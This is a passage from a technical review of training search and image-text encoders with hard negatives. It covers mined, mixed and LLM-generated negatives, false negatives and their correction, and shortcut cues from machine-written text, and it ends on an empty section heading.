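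Mining at every step is normally too slow. Xiong and colleagues needed about ten hours on one GPU to recompute their collection's vectors, but only ten seconds to build the search index from them. ADORE, a method from Zhan and colleagues, avoids the recomputation by freezing the document vectors and training only the query encoder. Their other method, STAR, keeps a fixed set of hard negatives but adds random ones with a small weight, so that training still covers the rest of the collection. The table gives their results on MS MARCO passages. The score is the same reciprocal-rank measure as before, and the last two columns give the average number of wrong passages ranked above the right one per query.

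| Training negatives | Score | Recall in top 100 | Wrong passages ranked above | Same, counting at most 200 per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.301 | 85.3% | 659 | 39.3 |
| BM25, fixed | 0.309 | 81.3% | 2,432 | 46.4 |
| ANCE, refreshed | 0.338 | 86.2% | 1,448 | 37.3 |
| BM25, then ADORE | 0.329 | 84.6% | 1,840 | 40.0 |
| STAR | 0.340 | 86.7% | 1,128 | 35.8 |
| STAR, then ADORE | 0.347 | 87.6% | 1,037 | 34.4 |

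Fixed BM25 negatives slightly improved the score for the top of the ranking compared with random negatives, but nearly quadrupled the total number of errors. That total is rather volatile, since 0.2% of the queries accounted for 60% of it with random negatives, but recall also fell by four points with BM25 negatives.

Much of the benefit that Xiong and colleagues found for BM25 negatives may have come from a weak baseline. Their baseline drew random negatives from the batch and scored 0.261. Zhan and colleagues got 0.264 that way, but 0.301 when they drew random negatives from the whole collection.

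ADORE took four hours on four GPUs, compared with 645 hours for ANCE, although both started from the same BM25-trained encoder. Freezing the document vectors has a drawback that might not show up in these scores. If a passage's vector doesn't record the dose, training the query encoder can't add it.

### Negatives mixed from vectors

Another way to keep negatives up to date is to skip text and images altogether and make new vectors from existing ones. Dong, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Hard Negative Samples for Contrastive Learning*, did this for images. For each image, they took the 32 negatives in the batch that the encoder currently scored highest, picked random pairs from them, and made eight new vectors of the form

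$$h = \alpha z_i + (1-\alpha) z_j$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the vectors of the pair and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1.

A mixture can be harder than either vector it came from. If two negatives each have a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the query and 0.50 to each other, their midpoint has a similarity of 0.87 to the query, because it lies between them, closer to the query's direction. In the worked example from the first section, it would outrank the positive, which scored 0.80.

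These negatives are as up to date as ANCE's ideal and take little extra computation, since the encoder has already computed the vectors. But adding them alone helped little. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, accuracy was 52.0% without the mixtures and 51.9% with them. Robinson and colleagues' weighting alone reached 58.7%, and the full method, which combines mixing, weighting and a correction for false negatives, reached 60.0%. On the other two datasets, the full method beat weighting alone by less than half a point. Mixing may help more in other set-ups. MoCHi, an earlier mixing method built on an image encoder called MoCo v2, scored 51.5% in the same comparison, compared with 47.7% for MoCo v2 itself.

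Unlike a passage mined by ANCE, a mixture is a vector with no accompanying image or sentence, so nobody can inspect it to judge whether it is wrong or whether a user could encounter something like it. It tests the encoder at a point in the vector space that might not correspond to any real item.

### Do stronger generators write harder negatives?

If good writing were enough to make a generated negative hard, better language models should produce better training data. Sinha's *Don't Retrieve, Generate* (2025, revised 2026) tested this with four language models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Phi-4 families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Given a query and its correct passage, each model wrote five passages of 75 to 100 words meant to resemble the correct one without answering the query. Sinha then trained DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on these negatives and tested it on ten datasets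 from BEIR, a benchmark that covers many kinds of search. For comparison, Sinha also trained DistilBERT on negatives mined with BM25 and with a cross-encoder, a slower model that reads the query and passage together.

The generated negatives consistently did worse than both kinds of mined negatives. Larger generators did not reliably produce better negatives. The 14-billion-parameter model beat the 30-billion one, which came last of the four in some settings.

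This fits the idea that hardness depends on the target, since none of the generators had information about what DistilBERT found difficult. But neither did BM25, and its negatives still did better, so something else must have contributed. I think the most likely explanation is that mined negatives are real documents from the collection, so whatever DistilBERT learns from them applies directly to the documents it will have to rank. Some generated passages may also have actually answered the query, or DistilBERT may have learned to recognize machine-written text. Scoring all the negatives with DistilBERT before training would help separate these explanations. If it gave the generated passages low scores, they were too easy, but if it scored them as high as the mined ones, something else was the problem.

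The result on size is weaker evidence than it looks because the models come from different families and so differ in more than their number of parameters. Qwen3's 30-billion-parameter model also uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, and all four models are small by current standards. The experiment makes it doubtful that a bigger generator automatically writes better negatives, but it doesn't show how today's strongest models would do, particularly if they were given the target's scores.

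### A case where generation looks better

*LLM-Guided Hard Negative Mining for Structured Product Data Matching* (2026) reports a more favourable result for recognizing when two shops are selling the same product. Trained with batch negatives, the encoder ranked the right match first only about 4.5% of the time on a set of computer listings, and training longer or on ten times more data did not help. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write four kinds of negatives: names that sound alike, swapped components, altered abbreviations, and related but different products. Swapped components worked best, with four negatives per positive and a prompt that asked the model to reason step by step. The whole set cost less than $1.50.

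Generation might suit this task because the likely errors are easy to predict and imitate. *Real-World End-to-End Product Entity Resolution* (2026) finds that a related collection is full of different products with nearly identical descriptions that differ only in details such as a version number or capacity. A developer can see from the data that a model might confuse such products, and a language model can create similar examples by changing one field. The errors of a general search model are far more varied. The comparison was also easier than Sinha's, because the generated negatives were compared with batch negatives rather than mined ones. Both results could be right if generated negatives are better than easy ones and worse than mined ones.

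However, the size of the improvement is unclear. With the best settings and a tenth of the labelled data, the encoder put the right match first 4.4% of the time, below the 4.5% ceiling the method was supposed to break. The abstract also reports 13.3% on a held-out test set, but gives no score on that set for an encoder trained the ordinary way.

The right match was among the first five results 55% of the time. Shuffling those five at random would put it first in at least 11% of searches, so the encoder ordered its own best candidates worse than chance. It may have systematically ranked near-duplicates above the right match, which is the fault that swapped components are meant to fix. The test itself may also have been flawed. For instance, if the collection included the listing used as the query, that listing would rank first almost every time, and better negatives would make little difference.

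Mined negatives can also help with product matching, which usually begins with blocking, a quick first pass that groups listings similar enough to be worth comparing. *Block-SCL* (2022) takes its hard negatives from those groups and reports better matching as a result. These negatives are real listings that the matching system would have to tell apart anyway, so they are the natural baseline for the negatives GPT-4o-mini makes by swapping components.

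## Negatives that are really correct answers

Two shops may list the same laptop without anyone having recorded the match. A search for hard negatives is likely to pick up the second listing because it closely resembles the first. The second listing is then a false negative, and training on it teaches the encoder that the two listings are different products.

Most training sets contain false negatives because nobody checks every item against every query. *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; also published as *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons*) explains that MS MARCO's annotators picked the relevant passages from a few that a baseline search system retrieved for each query. Developers treat the millions of remaining passages as wrong. In the version used in the paper, the average query has 1.1 passages labelled relevant.

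### Why harder searches find more of them

Suppose 1,000 candidates for a query include 10 correct passages that nobody labelled. If a developer picks negatives at random, 1% of them will be false negatives. But any working encoder scores correct passages above most wrong ones. If the 50 highest-scoring candidates include 8 of the 10, mining from those 50 raises the share of false negatives to 16%. A better encoder might put all 10 in its top 20, and then half of the 20 hardest negatives would be correct answers. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Trading Hard Negatives and True Negatives*, a paper on recommender systems, that the score can't separate hard negatives from false negatives because both score highly.

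Measured rates are higher than in this example. *NV-Retriever* (Moreira, Osmulski and colleagues, 2024) mined the passages most similar to each question as negatives and had Llama 3.1, a language model, judge a sample. Llama classified 38.8% of the negatives for Natural Questions and 47% of those for Stack Exchange as relevant. The paper also cites an earlier experiment from *RocketQA*, a paper on a search model, in which about 70% of the passages most similar to MS MARCO queries should have been labeled positive.

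### What they do to the encoder

False negatives tend to score highly, so InfoNCE usually pushes them away from the query harder than it pushes most true negatives. If the item at 0.75 in the first section's worked example were a correct answer, nearly all of the push would separate the query from that answer.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) give a real case in *ARHN*. For a query about normal numbers for glaucoma, the passage labelled correct gives normal eye pressure as 12 to 21 mm Hg, and a "negative" gives it as 10 to 21. The encoder can rank the first above the second only by relying on wording, length or some other detail that has little to do with answering the question. If the two passages had identical vectors, the first passage's pull on the query and the second's push would cancel out, and the loss could not fall below about 0.69.

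Contaminated hard negatives can still be better than easy ones. In Moreira and colleagues' experiments, an encoder trained on random negatives had an average nDCG@10 of 0.525 on three question-answering datasets, and one trained on unfiltered hard negatives averaged 0.541. (nDCG@10 is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results, and 1 is perfect.) Filtering out likely false negatives raised the average to 0.586.

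### Correcting the loss

Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, correct for false negatives on average, without working out which items they are. Let $\tau^+$ be the chance that a randomly drawn item is right for the query, and let $\tau^- = 1-\tau^+$. The distribution $p$ that supplies the negatives is then a mixture of right items, $p^+$, and wrong ones, $p^-$:

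$$p(x') = \tau^+ p^+(x') + \tau^- p^-(x')$$

Training should use negatives from $p^-$, but without labels a developer can only sample from $p$. Solving for the missing term gives

$$p^-(x') = \frac{p(x') - \tau^+ p^+(x')}{\tau^-}$$

With many negatives, the loss depends on them only through the average of $e^{s/t}$, so the same subtraction works on that average. Given $N$ items $u_i$ drawn from the data and $M$ items $v_j$ known to be right, the estimate is

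$$g = \max\left\{\frac{1}{\tau^-}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{s(x,u_i)/t} - \tau^+\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{s(x,v_j)/t}\right),\; e^{-1/t}\right\}$$

and $Ng$ replaces the sum over negatives in InfoNCE. The floor $e^{-1/t}$ is the lowest value the true average could have, because a cosine similarity cannot be less than −1. Without the floor, an unlucky sample could make the estimate negative. The right items can be altered copies of the query image, and $M=1$ is enough, so the method can reuse the positive that is already in the batch.

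Suppose the temperature $t$ is 0.5, right items have a similarity $s$ of 0.8, wrong ones have 0.1, and 10% of items are right. Then $e^{s/t}$ is 4.95 for right items and 1.22 for wrong ones, and its average over random draws is 1.59. Subtracting 0.1 × 4.95 from 1.59 and dividing by 0.9 recovers the 1.22. In Chuang and colleagues' experiments, this correction raised accuracy by about four points on STL10, an image dataset, and by one point on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

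The method requires a value for $\tau^+$, which developers usually have to estimate or tune. The derivation also assumes that $\tau^+$ is the same for every query. The table shows what happens in the example if the developer assumes 10% for every query but the true share varies.

| True share of right items | Average over random draws | Corrected estimate | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.26 | 0.85 | 1.22 |
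| 10% | 1.59 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 25% | 2.15 | 1.84 | 1.22 |

For rare kinds of items, the correction subtracts false negatives when there were few to begin with, which weakens the signal from true negatives. For common kinds, it leaves much of the effect of false negatives in place.

In medical data, the share of negatives that are really correct answers depends on how common each finding is. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models*, trained encoders on chest X-rays and their reports. The common findings they tested each appear in 10% to 25% of the reports, while many others are rare. Raising the assumed share from 5% to 10% improved the classification of common findings from 0.80 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect. But in a search task with many rare descriptions, the median rank of the right item worsened from 104 to 111. They then estimated a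 separate share for each sentence from the probability a language model gave it, assuming that likely sentences describe common findings. This avoided the trade-off, scoring 0.86 on classification with a median rank of 104, although they acknowledge that the assumption is hard to check.

Even with the right share, the correction can stop a useful negative from contributing to training. With the first section's temperature of 0.05 and 100 negatives, one scoring 0.75 and the rest 0.30, the average of exp(score/temperature) is about 33,000. With an assumed share of 1%, the correction subtracts about 89,000, so the estimate is set to its minimum value and the hard negative contributes no gradient, even if it is a real error.

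Robinson and colleagues tested the correction together with hard sampling, their method for favouring hard negatives. They trained four encoders on STL10, using both, either one alone, or neither. The encoder with both was the most accurate. Hard sampling alone and the correction alone gave similar results, and both beat the ordinary loss. So the correction helps with hard negatives, at least on images, but it is probably too weak for them, because the formula keeps $\tau^+$ at its original value even though favouring high scores raises the share of right items (from 1% to 16% in the example above). In their sentence experiments, combining hard sampling with any correction caused numerical problems.

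### Filtering by score

In text search, developers more often remove suspected false negatives before training. Moreira and colleagues score candidates with a separate "teacher" model and keep only negatives that score below 95% of the positive's score. If the positive scores 0.80, the cut-off is 0.76, so they would keep a negative that scores 0.75 and remove one that scores 0.77.

This rule averaged 0.586, compared with 0.570 for skipping the ten highest-scoring negatives and 0.576 for a fixed cut-off of 0.7. The same rule with the same teacher scored 0.581 elsewhere in the paper, so small differences between methods may be noise. In a larger experiment on 15 datasets, however, the rule scored 60.6 out of 100, compared with 51.4 for unfiltered hard negatives. According to the Llama judge, filtering roughly halved the number of false negatives, but about 17% of the negatives in Natural Questions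 and 24% in Stack Exchange would still be false.

*Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) still uses the 95% threshold, applying it to images of document pages. Other papers have changed what the filter measures. *RzenEmbed* (2025) drops a negative from the loss if it is too similar to the positive, rather than to the query. *Reason to Contrast* (2026) replaces the embedding scores with judgments from a stronger model and reports fewer false negatives and slightly higher accuracy (74.7% compared with 74.0%).

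### Relabelling with language models

Thakur and colleagues used language models to check the hard negatives in seven datasets with about 680,000 queries. GPT-4o-mini compared each query's hard negatives with its labelled answers, and the more expensive GPT-4o rechecked every query where GPT-4o-mini had found a false negative. By the paper's counts, 67% of the MS MARCO queries had at least one false negative, although its text says 56%. The figure for SciDocsRR, a collection of scientific papers, was 3%.

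They then trained E5, a small encoder with 110 million parameters, and the much larger Qwen2.5-7B on four versions of the data. They tested the resulting encoders on BEIR and on AIR-Bench, which uses test data generated by language models.

| Treatment of false negatives | E5, BEIR | E5, AIR-Bench | Qwen, BEIR | Qwen, AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left in | 0.508 | 0.368 | 0.504 | 0.348 |
| Whole training example dropped | 0.506 | 0.364 | not tested | not tested |
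| False negatives dropped | 0.511 | 0.374 | 0.502 | 0.348 |
| Relabelled as right answers | 0.515 | 0.386 | 0.518 | 0.365 |

Relabelling false negatives as correct answers worked best throughout. Dropping them did not improve the Qwen encoder and improved E5 only a little, so much of the gain from relabelling seems to come from the extra correct answers.

Choi and colleagues tried something similar with open models from the Qwen3 family. The model copied out the part of each passage that answered the query, if there was one, then ranked these extracts. They relabeled a negative as a positive if its extract ranked above the positive's, dropped it if it ranked lower but still contained part of an answer, and kept it as a negative if it contained no answer. E5 scored 0.521 on BEIR with the 32-billion-parameter judge and 0.501 with the 8-billion one.

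The smaller judge relabelled or removed an average of 7.0 of each query's 10 negatives, compared with 3.8 for the larger judge. The researchers suggest that the smaller judge discarded informative negatives. That is plausible, but it also changed nearly twice as many passages to positives, and incorrect positives could have caused the harm instead.

I would not rely much on the paper's other comparisons. Its scores for training on unrefined data match Thakur and colleagues' to three decimal places on all 16 datasets, so that baseline was probably taken from their paper rather than rerun. Its scores for relabelling alone also match theirs on all 16 datasets, but theirs are for a different treatment, dropping the negatives that GPT-4o-mini flagged, so this looks like a copying error.

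### Do generated negatives avoid the problem?

A generated negative can be a correct answer even when the generator was instructed to write a wrong one, because whether it is wrong depends on the image or query as well as on the alteration. If a model changes "a black dog" to "a dark dog", or "cat" to "kitten", the caption may still be true of the photograph, and a generator given only the caption can't check this.

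Passages have the same problem. In another of Choi and colleagues' examples, the query is when the United States adopted the Pledge of Allegiance. One passage gives June 22, 1942, as the date Congress recognized the pledge, and also mentions an attorney from Illinois. If a generator changed Illinois to Ohio, the passage would contain a mistake but still answer the query.

The false-negative rates above are all for mined examples, and measured rates for generated ones are hard to find. A developer could estimate the rate by mixing generated negatives with correct items and having people judge them without knowing which are which. If the judges found no correct answers among 200 generated negatives, the true rate would probably be below about 1.5%.

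Even a low rate of correct answers among generated negatives can rise if the developer keeps only the negatives that the target model scores highest. Suppose 2% of 1,000 generated passages actually answer the query. If 10 of those 20 are among the 50 passages the developer keeps, 20% of the kept negatives are correct answers.

Some filters also work poorly on generated negatives. *RzenEmbed* drops negatives that resemble the positive. A rule like this could remove "A white dog and a black cat", which is useful because it is deliberately almost identical to the correct caption.

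### Filters can remove the errors that matter

In the example with 1,000 candidates, the top 50 contained 8 correct passages and 42 wrong ones. Suppose a filter drops the 15 with the highest scores, of which 6 are correct and 9 are wrong. The share of correct passages among the negatives falls from 16% to 6%. But the filter also removes the encoder's 9 most confident errors, which users would see near the top of their results.

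Filtering by the target's own scores therefore takes little compute but is risky. If a developer applied the 95% rule with the target as its own teacher, the rule would remove every wrong passage that the target ranks above the right one. Those errors are what made ANCE's negatives attractive. *RRRA* (2025) argues more generally that a uniform filter may discard useful negatives and keep harmful ones. It instead adds a small network that estimates each candidate's chance of being a false negative. But that network uses the encoder's internal representations, so it might inherit some of the encoder's confident mistakes.

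A different model can keep errors that the target would have thrown away, provided it doesn't make the same ones. A later section examines whether it does. There is some reason to think models' errors differ, since Moreira and colleagues found that the top four negatives from different teachers overlapped by less than 30%. The second model also has to be good at finding false negatives. Thakur and colleagues tested six cross-encoders against GPT-4o's labels. The best on HotpotQA found 64% of the false negatives, and the best on the finance dataset FiQA found 53%. Thakur and colleagues suspect that the cross-encoders were themselves trained on contaminated data.

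GPT-4o also mistakes some good negatives for correct answers. For a query about whether *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur* is a food magazine, it flagged a passage about *Food & Wine* as correct. That passage is a good hard negative because it is about a food magazine, but not one of the two in the question. Dropping it removes a useful training example, while relabelling it as a positive trains the encoder to repeat GPT-4o's mistake.

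People can check a passage without relying on any model's scores, but they don't agree closely with the models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o scored 0.39 and GPT-4o-mini 0.32 against human judgments of 670 pairs. Choi and colleagues' judges scored between 0.31 and 0.37 on 500 pairs. Both samples came from queries where a model had already flagged something, so they probably contain more difficult cases than usual. Some queries are also vague enough that people might reasonably disagree.

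Checking every pair by hand would also take too long. The MS MARCO training data has about 12 million query and hard-negative pairs, which would take about 100,000 hours at 30 seconds each. A developer can still have people check a random sample of what the filter discards, especially passages that the target ranked above the right answer. If 20 of 200 discarded passages turn out to be wrong answers, the filter is discarding one real error for every nine false negatives. That might be too many for a medical search model if the 20 include wrong doses.

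## How a model can learn to spot generated text instead of wrong answers

Training can fail even if the generated negatives include no correct answers and exactly match the search model's real errors. If people wrote all the correct passages and a language model wrote all the wrong ones, the search model can lower its loss by detecting the language model's style. A cue like this, which reveals how an item was made, is an origin shortcut. It doesn't help the search model in a collection where people wrote both the right and wrong passages.

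### Style alone can lower the loss

An encoder might give a query's one correct passage, written by a person, and three generated negatives the same similarity of 0.70. At a temperature of 0.05, the loss is 1.39, the same as for a random guess among the four. If the encoder then learns only to subtract 0.30 from the score of any passage that reads like the generator's prose, the loss falls to 0.007, which leaves almost nothing for training to correct. But when the encoder has to rank four passages that people wrote, it still scores them all 0.70.

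Van den Oord and colleagues' result from the first section gives a rough idea of how strong the effect is. A passage's ideal score depends on how much more common its meaning and style are among correct passages than among negatives. Suppose a stock phrase appears in 60% of the generated negatives and 5% of the correct passages, regardless of topic. The ideal encoder would score a passage with the phrase 0.17 lower than the same passage without it, more than three times the gap between the positive and the hard negative in the first section's example. With 15 human-written negatives for every three generated ones, the penalty falls to 0.06. If the generator had also written the correct passages, the phrase would be equally common in both groups and the penalty would be zero.

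Search models can learn such cues even from ordinary data. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets that pair human-written passages with language-model rewrites. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured the rewrites on every dataset, although some differences were not statistically significant. In MS MARCO, the passages labelled correct tend to be more predictable, word by word, than the rest of the collection, and text from language models also tends to be more predictable.

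Huang and colleagues then trained BERT retrievers with different negatives and measured their preference between human and machine-written text on a scale from −1 (the top five results are all machine-written) to 1 (all human-written). A batch negative is another query's correct passage, so a retriever can't use style to tell correct passages from batch negatives. The average preference was −0.023 with batch negatives only, −0.097 with one mined negative added per query, and −0.109 with only the mined negative. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that changing the negatives also changes their difficulty and the number of false negatives, so style may not be the only cause.

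Generated negatives would presumably push the preference the other way, against machine-written text. That could also do harm, because some correct passages in a modern collection are machine-written.

### Training on generated negatives alone

Zhang and colleagues give the most detailed account of the problem in search. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on about 10,000 queries from each of four datasets. Each query had either 15 random negatives, 15 mined with BM25, up to 15 generated, or 15 mined plus three generated. The "plain" generated negatives came from an existing prompt, and the "reasoned" ones came from their own method, CausalNeg, which also adds a term to the loss. The table gives nDCG@10 on a scale of 0 to 100.

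| Negatives | mMARCO (Chinese) | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 66.48 | 54.49 | 76.70 | 53.56 | 62.81 |
| Mined | 68.82 | 55.88 | 77.15 | 56.75 | 64.65 |
| Plain generated | 0.00 | 6.82 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.71 |
| Reasoned generated | 34.58 | 11.17 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 11.45 |
| Mined and plain generated | 69.31 | 55.39 | 74.33 | 53.16 | 63.05 |
| CausalNeg (mined, reasoned and extra loss) | 71.78 | 57.23 | 78.17 | 59.02 | 66.55 |

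Adding three plain generated negatives to 15 mined ones worsened results on three of the four datasets and left the average barely above that for random negatives.

To find out why, the researchers clustered the vectors of 2,000 mMARCO queries and their correct passages, mined negatives and plain generated negatives. About 24% of the generated negatives fell into clusters that contained nothing else, while no other kind of item formed its own clusters. The researchers conclude that this is a random artefact of generation, because the affected queries varied between three runs. However, of the 1,085 queries affected at least once, 281 were affected in all three runs. Chance alone would have produced only about 24, so some queries evidently do lead the generator to write text that clusters separately.

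A language model then compared the isolated negatives with the ones that mixed normally and proposed 49 differences. The researchers kept those that held up on 500 new pairs and grouped them into six failure modes.

| Failure mode | Difference in frequency, isolated minus mixed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Content too general | +25.0 |
| Wrong domain or topic drift | +14.0 |
| Irrelevant or redundant material | +12.8 |
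| Avoiding the core information | +11.2 |
| Background only, instead of a wrong name or date | +11.0 for background only, −15.0 for a wrong name or date |
| Middling detail, instead of very specific detail | +13.3 for middling, −14.0 for very specific |

Generic content was the most common fault in both groups, appearing in 89% of the isolated negatives and 64% of the others. The fifth row is the most useful for writing prompts because it suggests that the better negatives change a particular fact, while the worse ones are just vague.

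### Did the generated negatives do harm late in training?

During training on the mixture, the average softmax share of a generated negative fell from 0.058 to 0.00004. It started at 1.34 times a mined negative's share and ended at about a 200th of it. The paper attributes this to an origin shortcut, meaning that the encoder learned to recognize generated text. But the share would also collapse if the encoder had learned what was wrong with the passages, which is the purpose of training on them. The timing of the drop varied between comparisons. At the tenth checkpoint, generated negatives still had a larger share than mined ones in one comparison, but less than a hundredth of the mined ones' share in another.

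Zhang and colleagues also report that the gradient from generated negatives persisted after their share fell sharply. Its size rose from 0.91 to 1.42 times that of the mined negatives' gradient, and it became less opposed to the positive's gradient, with the cosine going from −0.73 to −0.24. They conclude that generated negatives were still changing the encoder, in a direction more related to a text's origin than to its relevance.

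The gradient ratio of 1.42 is hard to reconcile with InfoNCE, where the gradient of the loss with respect to a negative's similarity score has a magnitude equal to the negative's softmax share divided by the temperature. A negative with 1/200 of another's share could produce 1.42 times the gradient only if its similarity score were about 300 times as sensitive to the encoder's weights. The ratio more likely compares gradients before the loss weights them by share. If so, it doesn't show that generated negatives had much effect late in training, and the damage on Natural Questions and TriviaQA may have come from the early steps, when generated negatives still had a large share.

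### A general defect or a fault of the set-up?

The near-zero scores for generated negatives are probably specific to this experiment. A random ranking would also score 0.00, since it would put a given passage in the top ten of 100,000 only once in 10,000 queries. The loss given in the paper compares each correct passage only with the query's own mined and generated negatives, and leaves out the rest of the batch. If the training code did the same, the encoder in the generated-only runs never trained on a wrong passage from the real collection, so it could always separate right from wrong by style alone. The missing batch negatives can't be the whole explanation, because the mined-only run would have lacked them too and it did well. The collapse seems to require both leaving out batch negatives and using only generated ones.

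Generated negatives did much less damage in other set-ups. The loss in *Don't Retrieve, Generate* also uses the other passages in a batch of 16. DistilBERT averaged between 0.247 and 0.314 with generated negatives, against 0.359 with BM25 negatives and 0.366 with cross-encoder ones. The 0.314 is doubtful, because at least seven of the ten scores behind it are identical to those for the same generator's negatives mixed with BM25 ones. The generated passages' similarities to the query were clustered near 1, while the mined passages' similarities were more spread out. That makes it less likely that the generated passages were too easy. Other possible causes are that some of them correctly answered the query, or that the model learned to spot generated text.

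The prompt for the plain negatives above comes from *SyNeg* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), which fine-tuned BGE, an encoder already trained for search. Generated negatives alone raised BGE's score on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, from 72.4 to 77.6, but lowered it from 45.0 to 41.3 on FiQA and from 88.6 to 85.0 on Quora, a set of duplicate questions. When every query had one generated negative alongside retrieved ones, all three scores rose, to 82.4, 48.2 and 89.3. Li and colleagues attribute the poor results to negatives that are too hard to learn from, though an origin shortcut would explain them equally well. Their best ratio was about 0.7 generated negatives per correct passage. The CausalNeg experiments used three, so they may have tested the older method at a ratio where it does especially badly.

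The shortcut should disappear if the generator also writes the correct passages. GPT-4 wrote both the correct passages and the negatives in Wang and colleagues' experiment, described in the first section, and an encoder trained only on this synthetic data did well. Shao, Qiao and colleagues (2025) provide a partial comparison in *ReasonIR*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on public data and two kinds of synthetic data, with batch negatives throughout, and tested it on BRIGHT, a benchmark of queries that require reasoning. Training on public data alone gave a score of 19.6. Adding queries with real correct documents and generated negatives raised this to 20.9, while instead adding data in which the generator also wrote the correct documents raised it to 23.2. Adding both kinds gave 24.4.

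The order fits the theory, but query length could also explain the difference, because the fully generated data had much longer queries and BRIGHT's queries are long. Rerunning the generated-only arm of the CausalNeg experiment with batch negatives would be a more direct test. If the score recovered to roughly the mined-only level, that would show that the set-up caused the collapse.

### Changing one requirement at a time

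CausalNeg has two parts, one for writing the negatives and one for training on them. The first treats a relevant passage as one that meets several requirements at once. If a query asks for the starting dose of an asthma drug for children, the passage has to be about that drug, about children, and about the starting dose. A good negative meets all but one of these requirements, for example by giving the starting dose for adults.

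The generator first explains why the correct passage answers the query, then splits the explanation into four to eight parts and marks the critical ones. For each critical part, it plans two or three ways to break it, such as substituting a related name, shifting to a neighbouring question, or violating a limit of time, place or quantity, and writes one passage for each plan. The prompt includes three mined negatives as examples of style, with an instruction to rewrite one of them where possible, keeping its noise, instead of starting from scratch.

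The share of isolated negatives fell from 24% to 3%. The average similarity to the query fell from 0.631 to 0.516, close to the 0.529 average for mined negatives. These changes were still not enough when the encoder trained on these negatives alone, as the scores for Natural Questions and TriviaQA show.

The prompt also forbids passages that answer the query in any form, even incorrectly. This reduces the risk of false negatives, but it also rules out a passage that gives the wrong dose for children. A generator that followed the instruction strictly would never write that error, which caused 75% of the cost in the second section's medical example.

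### Keeping generated negatives hard during training

The second part adds a term to the loss. For each query, it converts the similarities of all the negatives into softmax shares, then does two things:

- It maximizes the entropy of the shares within the generated group, $-\sum_i \tilde p_i \log \tilde p_i$, where $\tilde p_i$ is a generated negative's share of the group's total.
- It pulls the group's total share towards its share of the negatives by number, which is one sixth when there are three generated and 15 mined.

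Only the vectors of the generated negatives receive gradients from this term, so it leaves the mined ones alone.

The entropy term draws the scores of a query's generated negatives together. Its stated aim is instead to spread them across the same range as the mined negatives' scores, so that a negative's origin can't be predicted from its score. At the paper's temperature of 0.1, three generated negatives with similarities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.83, whereas three with identical similarities have the maximum, 1.10. Combined with the second term, the entropy term keeps the generated negatives roughly as hard as the mined ones, which may be why it helps.

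On TriviaQA, mined negatives alone scored 56.75, while the plain mixture scored 53.16. Replacing the plain negatives with reasoned ones raised the mixture's score to 57.61, and adding the extra loss to the plain ones raised it to 57.11, so either change alone did little more than make up for that drop. Doing both gave 59.02. Using ten reasoned negatives per query instead of three brought the score to 60.65.

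These improvements in retrieval are real but may be slightly overstated. CausalNeg had 18 negatives per query while the mined-only run had 15, and the researchers tuned the extra loss's settings on the same TriviaQA score they report. All the results come from one small encoder.

The experiments did not measure whether the generated negatives match the retriever's real errors. Better retrieval is direct evidence that training removes errors (the third premise in the second section), but the gain could come from types of error that the negatives never included. This would be fairly easy to check, because each generated passage comes with a record of the requirement it breaks. A developer could label the wrong passages that the mined-only encoder ranks first by the requirement each one breaks, then compare how often each requirement appears in the two sets.

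### Caption tests that need no image

Researchers testing image-text encoders ran into a similar problem three years earlier. In these tests, a model gets an image with two captions, one right and one altered, and is scored on how often it picks the right one. Rules generated most of the altered captions, including ones like "olives and grapes inside a plate". In *SUGARCREPE*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried two models that were given only the captions, Vera, which rates how plausible a statement is, and a model that checks grammar. On 9 of 10 benchmark tasks, one of these text-only models beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

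Encoders trained on rule-made captions had apparently learned the same cues. NegCLIP, which was fine-tuned on captions with something replaced, beat ordinary fine-tuning by 17 points (94.5% to 77.1%) on a rule-made test of the same kind. On the replacement captions in SugarCrepe, the researchers' new test, it led by less than four points (88.3% to 84.8%).

SugarCrepe used ChatGPT to write fluent, plausible wrong captions, and people removed the ones that were true of the image. A filter then balanced what remained. For each pair of captions, it subtracts Vera's score for the wrong caption from its score for the right one, does the same with the grammar checker's scores, and places the pair in a grid according to the two differences. Each cell has an opposite, where both differences have the opposite sign. If one cell holds 90 pairs and its opposite holds 30, the filter keeps a random 30 of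 the 90, so Vera is right about half of the remaining 60. In the final 7,512 examples, both blind models scored between 49% and 50% on every type of alteration.

However, the filter balances only the cues that those two models detect. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) trained a captioning model and tested it without the images. It averaged 82.4% on SugarCrepe, compared with 72.9% for a standard CLIP model. One cue was length. Some wrong captions add an object, which makes them longer, and a language model gives longer sentences a lower total probability. Choosing the more probable caption was right 92% of the time on those examples.

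The grammar checker used in the filter scored 46% on the same examples, but two closely related models scored 89% and 97%. The wording mattered less when the alteration replaced an object. The blind captioner scored 72% on those examples and CLIP scored 91%, so CLIP must have been using the image. A high blind score makes a good score on the test weak evidence of understanding the image, but it doesn't prove that CLIP relies on wording.

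Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking right and wrong captions from the same source, using several of each, and requiring models to correctly match images to captions and captions to images within each group. The next section covers newer blind tests and training on altered captions that are still true.

### Checking for an origin shortcut

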